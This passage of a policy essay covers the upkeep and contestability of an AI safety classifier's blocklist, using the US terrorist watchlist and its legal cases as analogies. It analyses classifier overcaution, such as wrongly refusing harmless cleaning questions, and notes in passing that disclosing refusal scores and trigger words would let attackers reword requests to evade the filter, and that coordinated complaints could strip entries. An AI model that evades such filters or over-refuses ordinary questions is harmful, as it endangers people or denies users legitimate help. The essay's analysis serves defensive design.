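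The number of recent flags is poor evidence for renewing an entry. An overbroad entry that blocks every question about bathroom floors will have thousands of flags, while an entry on a rare poison may have none for years and still be worth keeping because the poison is still dangerous. For severe harms, a specialist's explanation of why the danger persists should count as fresh evidence, as it does when somebody first proposes the entry.

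Spot checks can then catch reasons copied from last year. The California Code of Regulations' *Audits of Records in a Shared Gang Database* requires checks on randomly selected records at least three times a year. For older records, the checks cover both the scheduled purge date and the supporting documents. A company could have a second person recheck 30 random renewals each quarter without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. If one renewal in ten is unjustified, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

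The software should calculate the next review date itself and reject any date beyond the maximum interval. It should count from the day somebody examined the whole entry, so that correcting a spelling mistake doesn't postpone the next review. The starting point needs a definition because, in Texas, the operator manual and the software counted a new record's retention period from different dates, and the auditors warned that this could lead to records being kept too long.

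### The cost in staff time

Review takes time that the same people could spend finding new dangers. At 15 minutes an entry, checking 4,000 entries every year takes 1,000 hours, more than half a working year for one person. Checking them every five years takes an average of 200 hours a year. California's agencies had far more than 4,000 records, and their complaint about resources was probably genuine.

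Expiry can save some of this time, because an owner who no longer needs an entry can let it lapse without writing anything. It also discourages people from adding entries they won't want to defend later. The saving disappears if owners renew everything out of caution, so the company should make clear that they can let minor entries lapse and that nobody will be blamed for it.

Most of the remaining reduction in review work comes from using different intervals for different harms. Reviewers can also check related entries together. If 60 entries name brands of the same type of cleaner, one chemist can check them all in an afternoon, while 60 separate owners would each have to look up the same reaction.

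### A schedule with three tiers

The schedule below is for an invented classifier with 4,000 entries. An entry's tier depends on what could happen if only that entry were removed. The rule against helping anyone expose a person to toxic gas belongs in the top tier. The entry for one brand of drain cleaner belongs in the bottom tier. Its fumes could once have killed someone, but the toxic gas rule would still cover a poisoner who asked about it.

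| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the entry disappeared | Someone could die or suffer permanent injury | Serious loss that people can usually recover from | Minor harm, or harm that another entry also covers |
| Example | Help with gassing a neighbour | Help with writing a fake invoice | One brand of drain cleaner |
| Number of entries | 400 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Time between checks | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
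| Who can renew it | The owner and an outside specialist | The owner, with a second reader | The owner |
| If nobody acts | It keeps blocking, and the overdue check goes to a senior manager | It keeps blocking for 30 days, then only logs for 90 days, then lapses | It only logs for 60 days, then lapses |

This comes to 1,800 checks a year instead of 4,000, or 450 hours at 15 minutes each, though top-tier entries will take longer. If d = 0.1 and the checks are error-free, about 460 entries would be stale at any moment, only about 20 of them in the top tier. These intervals are a starting point, and a team that measures a higher d for brand names should check those names more often.

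An entry in a low tier can still affect many people. One stale brand name could block more harmless questions than the whole top tier. The owner of the list should therefore look at the 20 entries with the most flags every quarter, regardless of their tier or next check date.

When the team introduces the schedule, it should spread the first review dates over the full interval, beginning with the entries that have gone longest without a check. If all 2,400 bottom-tier entries came due on the same day, their owners would either renew them without reading them or let hundreds of useful ones lapse.

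Top-tier entries should never lapse automatically. People miss review dates because they are busy or have left, so a missed date is not evidence that the danger has passed. Even a short gap could let through a request that gets someone killed, and logging would reveal that request only after the assistant had answered it. Keeping a stale entry for a few more months denies some users a useful answer, which matters, but the company can correct that mistake later.

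Because top-tier entries don't expire, a missed check needs some other consequence, or the tier will end up like the prison records in Texas. The company could block new entries in a category while any of that category's top-tier checks is more than a month overdue. People who want new entries would then have a reason to press for a proper review of the old ones. It should still be possible to remove a top-tier entry, but only if its owner and a specialist decide to do so and give their reasons in the entry record.

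A temporary safety margin around a top-tier rule should have its own entry and date. Anthropic's broad block on biology questions, for example, could not safely have expired on a fixed day, because the company first needed a narrower classifier to replace it. When the date for a margin like that arrives, a named person should have to either switch to the narrower rule or explain in writing why it isn't ready.

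## Letting affected people contest a decision or a category

Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision, or the definition behind it, and have it corrected. Audits and scheduled reviews find mistakes only when somebody inside the organisation looks, but a person whose question about vinegar and bleach gets a refusal already knows about a mistake.

To challenge a refusal successfully, a person first needs notice that a classifier stopped the answer and a rough explanation of why. They then need a chance to respond, for instance by explaining that they have already used the descaler and want to avoid an accident. Someone who didn't make the original decision has to review it and be able to offer a remedy, in this case the missing safety advice. If the entry was at fault, its owner also has to correct it, or the next person in the same situation will get the same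 refusal.

The last step is easy to skip because the person who complained is already satisfied. It also requires a different argument. Someone contesting a decision argues that the classifier misjudged their question, but to contest the category they have to argue that the rule should not cover questions like theirs, even if the classifier applied it correctly. On the terrorist watchlist, the two challenges are nearly the same, since an entry is one person's record and correcting it settles that person's case. With a classifier, a company can reverse a hundred refusals about bleach one at a time without changing the rule.

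### How a traveller challenges the watchlist

Travelers who keep getting pulled aside at US airports can file an inquiry with the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP), which the Transportation Security Administration runs for the Department of Homeland Security. Most inquiries have nothing to do with the watchlist. Of the roughly 20,000 that US persons filed between December 2021 and September 2023, GAO found that only 289 came from people who were on the list or had been mistaken for someone on it.

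In those cases TRIP involves the Threat Screening Center, which checks with the agencies that supplied the information and decides whether to keep, change or remove the entry. The traveller then gets a letter, which does not reveal whether they were ever on the list. It may state that the government has made any necessary changes, and may include a seven-digit number to enter when booking flights, so that screeners stop confusing the traveller with someone else.

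Until 2014 this was nearly the whole process, even for people who could not board a plane. Several of them sued in *Latif v. Holder*, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, in its *Opinion and Order* (2014), ruled that the process violated their constitutional right to due process. The court weighed what the travellers stood to lose, how likely the process was to make mistakes that better procedures could prevent, and what the government needed to protect. It ruled for the travellers even though it accepted that no government interest is more compelling than national security.

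An agency needs only reasonable suspicion to list somebody, and the traveller could not see the reasons, so the record contained only the government's side. The court thought this combination of a low standard and a one-sided record would probably leave simple factual errors uncorrected, even those with "potentially easy, ready, and persuasive explanations". Suing afterwards did little to help, because a judge would only check whether the same record met the same standard.

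The court required the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the No Fly List and to give reasons specific enough to answer, but it did not order the government to hand over classified evidence. An unclassified summary could be enough, or the government could show the full reasons to a lawyer with a security clearance. The government could still withhold reasons altogether, but it had to decide this case by case, considering the sensitivity of the information, the threat, and other ways for the traveller to respond. A court could then review that decision.

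The government revised the process, and the same court found in its *Opinion and Order* (2016) that the revised process satisfied most of the requirements "in principle". According to a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, several courts had upheld the revised process by 2023, though other challenges were continuing.

US persons on the No Fly List who have been through the ordinary process can now take two further steps. First, they can ask for confirmation of their status and, where possible, the reasons for it, and then submit evidence. After that, they can appeal to the head of the Transportation Security Administration, who can keep them on the list, remove them, or send the case back to the Center. In the period GAO examined, nine people asked for more information. One was removed from the list, and the other eight cases were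 still open when the period ended. One person made a final-stage appeal and stayed on the list.

Those numbers suggest that the later stages are slow, but they are too small to show whether those stages are fair. The process had no overall time limits, and GAO recommended that the agencies set some. If a traveller who has filed an inquiry also sues, the Center gives the agencies ten days to send any information that might change the person's status, a deadline that ordinary complaints don't have.

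The process also covers only travel problems. Just Security notes that it offers nothing to people who suffer other consequences, such as the frozen bank accounts that some have blamed on the list. Citizens of other countries can't use it to learn their status.

### Who complains, and how often they succeed

In 2023 the Senate committee's staff complained that TRIP did not tell Congress how many errors its work had corrected. Two years later, GAO published the outcomes of the 289 watchlist-related inquiries.

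| Outcome | Inquiries | On the watchlist at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| No change in status | 171 | Yes |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | Yes |
| Moved to a less severe part of it | 9 | Yes |
| Mistaken for somebody on it | 21 | No |

Excluding the 21 cases of mistaken identity, 268 inquiries came from people who were on the list, and the government changed the status of 97 of them, or 36%. That rate is high, given that most applicants never learn what allegations they are answering. The Center was supposed to review US persons' records twice a year, so many of the 97 had probably been due for at least one review before they complained. Either reviewers missed the problem, the review never took place, or the complaint included new information.

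The 36% is not an error rate for the whole list, because the people who complain are not a random sample of it. They have noticed a problem, know where to report it, and are willing to draw attention to themselves. An innocent engineer who misses a connecting flight every month is more likely to file an inquiry than somebody planning an attack, which pushes the success rate up. But an unchanged status doesn't prove that an entry was sound, since the applicant may have had a good explanation for evidence that nobody showed them.

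The 97 changes amount to about 1.6% of the roughly 6,000 Americans on the list. If 36% of all their entries needed changing, the total would be more than 2,000. The true number is probably between these two, but complaints alone can't narrow the range, so a random audit is still necessary.

People are poor judges of whether they are on the watchlist. Of 370 people who believed in 2022 that they were on it, only nine were. Extra screening often has other causes. The Senate committee's staff counted at least 22 reasons why a traveller might get it, and random selection accounts for most of the screening that the Transportation Security Administration assigns in advance. Notice would also help the other 361 people, who would learn that their trouble had some other cause.

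### A form filled in backwards

In November 2004 an FBI agent in California filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. He was supposed to tick the watchlists she should *not* be on. Instead, he ticked the four he wanted her on and left the other two blank, including the No Fly List. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019) reproduces the form and recounts what followed.

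In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim, who was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair, and held her for about two hours. An official told her that her name was now off the list, and she flew to a conference the next day. Two months later, airline staff in Kuala Lumpur refused to let her board a flight back to Stanford. She filed a complaint that month. Almost a year later, the government replied only that it had corrected its records where it found that they needed correcting, so she could not tell whether it had corrected hers.

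By then she had sued. According to the *Latif* ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, the government had privately concluded by February 2006 that she had no link to terrorism. But the mistake on the form did not come to light until 2013. A judge in California then ordered the government to purge references to the 2004 nomination from all its databases. The case had lasted almost a decade, and her lawyers had worked without pay, hoping to recover their fees if they won.

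The backwards form was a clerical error, and a follow-up message asking the agent "Did you mean to ban her from flying?" would have caught it. Correcting the form would not have cleared her, because the agent had meant to put her on several other lists, including one for extra airport screening. The government eventually conceded that she had never posed a threat to national security. Discovering that required asking why she was of interest at all, not just checking the paperwork, and an ordinary complaint gave her no way to do that.

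Her case also shows that correcting an entry may not undo its effects. Removing her from the No Fly List took days at most, but the State Department had revoked her student visa within a month of the arrest, and a consular officer later wrote "Terrorist" on the form refusing her another. She still had not been able to return to the United States when the appeals court ruled in 2019. Similarly, a company that corrects an entry also needs to trace and undo any warning, ban or account note that resulted from the old verdict.

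### Would notice help terrorists?

In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the government tell Americans they are on the Selectee List if officers have sent them to extra screening several times and they have filed a complaint (Recommendation 7 of its watchlist report). According to Just Security, the board also suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearances see classified evidence on their clients' behalf. Board member Beth Williams dissented, arguing that notice would help terrorists.

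Her concern is reasonable, and the government generally keeps the list secret for the same reason. Answers to people who are *not* on the list would also be informative. If every listed person who qualified got a clear yes, a group could have all its members complain and then send a member who got a different answer.

The conditions in the recommendation reduce this danger by limiting notice to people who have already gone through repeated extra screening and so have grounds for suspicion. A group could also learn a good deal by having its members fly a few times. But because so much screening is random, a plotter could not be sure what a search meant, and would still learn something new from an official letter.

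The No Fly List could help test whether notice lets people evade investigation, because the government has been confirming some people's status on it since the *Latif* ruling. The government is in the best position to know whether this has helped any of them do so. Without such evidence, how strong the case for notice seems depends on whether one worries more about people like Ibrahim or about the rare plotter. The recommendation has poor prospects in any case. President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members within days of the report, and by April 2026 Williams was its only remaining member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

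### What a refusal can explain

The argument for hiding a decision is weaker for an AI classifier than for the watchlist, because users can see a refusal and easily test its limits, while a suspect has to buy a plane ticket to test the watchlist. The exception is a system that silently passes a request to a weaker model or gives a deliberately vague answer. This leaves a poisoner unsure whether the system flagged the request, but a chemistry teacher who gets a poor answer also won't know there is a decision to contest.

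Reasons can be more or less detailed, and each extra detail helps honest and dishonest users by different amounts. For the bathroom question, the options might be these.

| What the company discloses | Example | Use to the person with the wet floor | Use to a poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a classifier blocked the answer | "A safety filter stopped this answer" | Knows to complain, but not what about | Almost none |
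| The category | "Dangerous chemicals" | Can explain that the question was about cleaning safely | Very little, since the subject was obvious |
| The rule | "We don't help with producing toxic gases, including from household products" | Can argue that the rule shouldn't cover preventing accidents | Some, because it hints at what the rule leaves out |
| The score and the words that raised it | "0.83, mainly because of 'vinegar' and 'bleach'" | Hardly any more | A great deal, because they can change words and watch the score fall |

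The company should probably state the rule for most entries. The rule gives users enough to challenge the category, and a rule on household cleaners, for example, reveals only what is already printed on the bottle. Exact scores should stay private. For the few entries where even the rule would help an attacker, such as a list of unusual ingredients for a nerve agent, the company can name only the category.

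The *Latif* ruling suggests how to draw that line. The company should decide entry by entry whether to withhold the rule, and record why, so that it doesn't keep rules about drain cleaner secret just because rules about nerve agents need to be. A university's biosafety officer could also take a role like the security-cleared lawyer's, signing a confidentiality agreement, reading the restricted rule and arguing on a researcher's behalf.

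The explanation also has to come from the classifier's record of which entry it applied. If the chatbot writes the explanation instead, it may give a plausible reason unrelated to the block, and the user will use their one complaint to contest a rule that wasn't involved.

### What AI users can do now

The most formal appeals procedure at AI companies is for people who lose their accounts. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, a Claude user can log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and the Safeguards team may then investigate. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. The Safeguards team also designs the systems that detect violations, so the review is not very independent unless different people within the team handle appeals.

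Anthropic publishes the results every six months. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and a later edition of the same page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 3% |
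| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

About one ban in 800 ended in a successful appeal in the last of these periods. The rate could be this low even if many bans were wrong, and it isn't comparable to the 36% for the watchlist, which measures something different. Spammers who run thousands of accounts have nothing to lose by appealing, which would lower the success rate. Many people with a sound case probably open another account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing. A reviewer who checks only whether the user broke the written policy will also reject every appeal based on a fault in the policy.

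The number of bans then jumped to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total alone doesn't show whether misuse rose, detection improved or somebody registered millions of fake accounts. In 2025 Anthropic said it might act against users who violated its usage policy. Later editions also cite its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so older and newer totals may not count the same things. The wording changed before the jump, so it can't explain the increase.

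None of these totals is broken down by rule. An account opened from an unsupported country counts the same as one whose owner asked about nerve gas, so the totals don't show which category causes the most mistaken bans. A table of appeals and reversals by category would be much more useful to outsiders and would disclose very little sensitive information.

Someone who gets a single wrong refusal has fewer options than someone who loses an account. ChatGPT and Claude both have a thumbs-down button for reporting a bad answer. These reports may help the companies find faulty entries, but the user gets no reasons, no decision and no right to a reply.

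Professionals can sometimes get approval for requests that a classifier would otherwise block. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let security specialists apply for looser restrictions on defensive work, such as finding flaws in software. OpenAI has also offered special access to vetted life-science customers. These programmes are sensible because a dangerous request from a stranger may have the same wording as a routine one from a hospital laboratory.

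Verified access exempts a person without correcting the category. Border officials can similarly create a watchlist override for a traveller they have misidentified, so that officers stop referring that traveller for extra screening. Students, hobbyists and researchers at small institutions may find it harder to prove who they are, and nobody should need a professional licence to ask an everyday question about bathroom cleaners. If a company exempts its virologists from an overbroad biology rule, it also loses complaints from the people best able to explain what is wrong with the rule. Companies should therefore ask each approved applicant which refusals led them to apply, and count the answers as complaints about the entries that caused those refusals.

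### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes several of these steps legal duties. A hosting service must generally give a user its reasons when it removes or restricts their content, or suspends their account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, whether the service used automated means, and how to challenge the decision.

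Larger online platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not leave the outcome entirely to automated systems. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, usually at little or no cost. The platform must engage with that body in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement.

These rules fit chatbot refusals poorly. The law was written for services that store users' content, and its complaint and outside-dispute rules apply only to platforms that spread that content to the public, which a private chat usually does not do. A refusal also withholds the chatbot's answer rather than restricting content the user supplied. Account suspensions, shared chats and public galleries of custom chatbots look closer to what the law covers, though how it applies to each service is partly unsettled.

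Anthropic accepts that the EU Digital Services Act applies to some of what it does. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining automatic detection with user reports for the services the law covers, and blocking certain web addresses from search results, partly through an outside search provider. This is closer to traditional moderation than to a model refusing to answer a question about bleach.

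Even where the Act clearly applies, these procedures deal with individual decisions. A dispute body can find that a platform wrongly removed a post, but the platform doesn't have to rewrite the rule that led to the removal. The Act does require companies to apply their terms proportionately and with regard for fundamental rights, so a user has some basis for challenging an overbroad category. That argument is harder to make, and few people would pursue it over one blocked post.

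### Appealing against a secret list

A user can win an appeal without changing the definition behind the decision, as Meta's list of dangerous people and organisations shows. In 2020 Facebook removed a post containing a quote attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. The user had posted it to criticise Donald Trump's presidency. But Goebbels was on the company's internal list, and reviewers treated quoting a listed person as support unless the user made clear that it wasn't.

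Meta's Oversight Board reversed the removal in January 2021. It noted that the public rules didn't explain this presumption and recommended that Meta publish its list, or at least some examples of who was on it. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but can decline its policy recommendations. It kept the list private, arguing that publication could endanger its staff and help banned groups get around the rules.

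The list stayed secret until October 2021, when The Intercept, an American news site, published a leaked version with more than 4,000 people and groups on it. Outsiders could then discuss whether particular names belonged there. The leak slightly weakens the argument for secrecy, because a determined group could then check whether it was listed, while most users still had no official list to consult. But it doesn't refute the argument, because publishing every update would tell a group exactly when Meta had identified its new name.

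A middle course seems possible, in which Meta would publish the names already on public government lists, since those groups can look themselves up, and withhold only those it added on its own evidence. Users would then know that quoting Goebbels carried a risk, and could add a sentence of explanation or challenge the rule. The Board's later review of "shaheed" did change a rule, but it began with a request from Meta rather than a user's appeal.

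### When complaints should trigger a review

A company can link each complaint to a definition by recording which entry caused the disputed refusal. A reviewer who upholds a complaint then answers the auditors' two questions. The company sends classifier errors to the people who train the model and counts definition errors against the entry.

Suppose five such findings within 90 days, from five different users, oblige the owner to review the entry within two weeks. The household-products entry wrongly blocks 1,000 questions a month. If one user in 200 complains and the reviewer upholds 60% of the complaints, the company gets:

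1,000 × 0.005 × 0.6 = 3 findings a month

The review would start in just under two months. An entry that wrongly blocks only 50 questions a month would produce about one finding every seven months and would almost never reach five findings in 90 days. The company therefore needs another trigger for rarely used entries, such as two upheld complaints among the last three, however long they took to arrive. With one complaint every four months, this rule would usually start a review within about a year. If the entry was sound and reviewers wrongly upheld one complaint in ten, any given three complaints would trigger a needless review about 3% of the time.

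Complaints should trigger a review but never remove an entry automatically. People who want to poison someone can also complain, and a group of them could easily agree to claim they only wanted to unblock a sink. Counting only upheld complaints from separate people makes this harder. Having someone other than the entry's owner approve the result protects against an owner who defends a bad rule out of pride. The owner should either change the entry or record why they didn't. The company should tell everyone whose complaint contributed to the review what was decided, and offer them the answer they originally wanted if the rule now allows it.

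The arrangement still relies on people being willing to complain. Many will reword the question, look elsewhere or assume they did something wrong. Somebody worried about an abusive partner may not want to explain to a stranger why they asked about poisons. People who write in a language the reviewers don't read well will probably win less often. Others use an assistant built into a shop's website and don't know which company's classifier refused them. An audit's random sample of flags covers all of these people, so the company should compare the audit results with the complaints. If an entry causes many wrong refusals in the audit but few complaints, the complaint procedure isn't reaching the people the entry affects.

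Complaints are even less likely to reveal omissions, because the person who got the dangerous answer won't object and the victim never sees the conversation. The company needs a separate way for outsiders such as doctors, police officers and poisons information centres to report harm. It should review the definition after one credible report of a poisoning, rather than wait for five.
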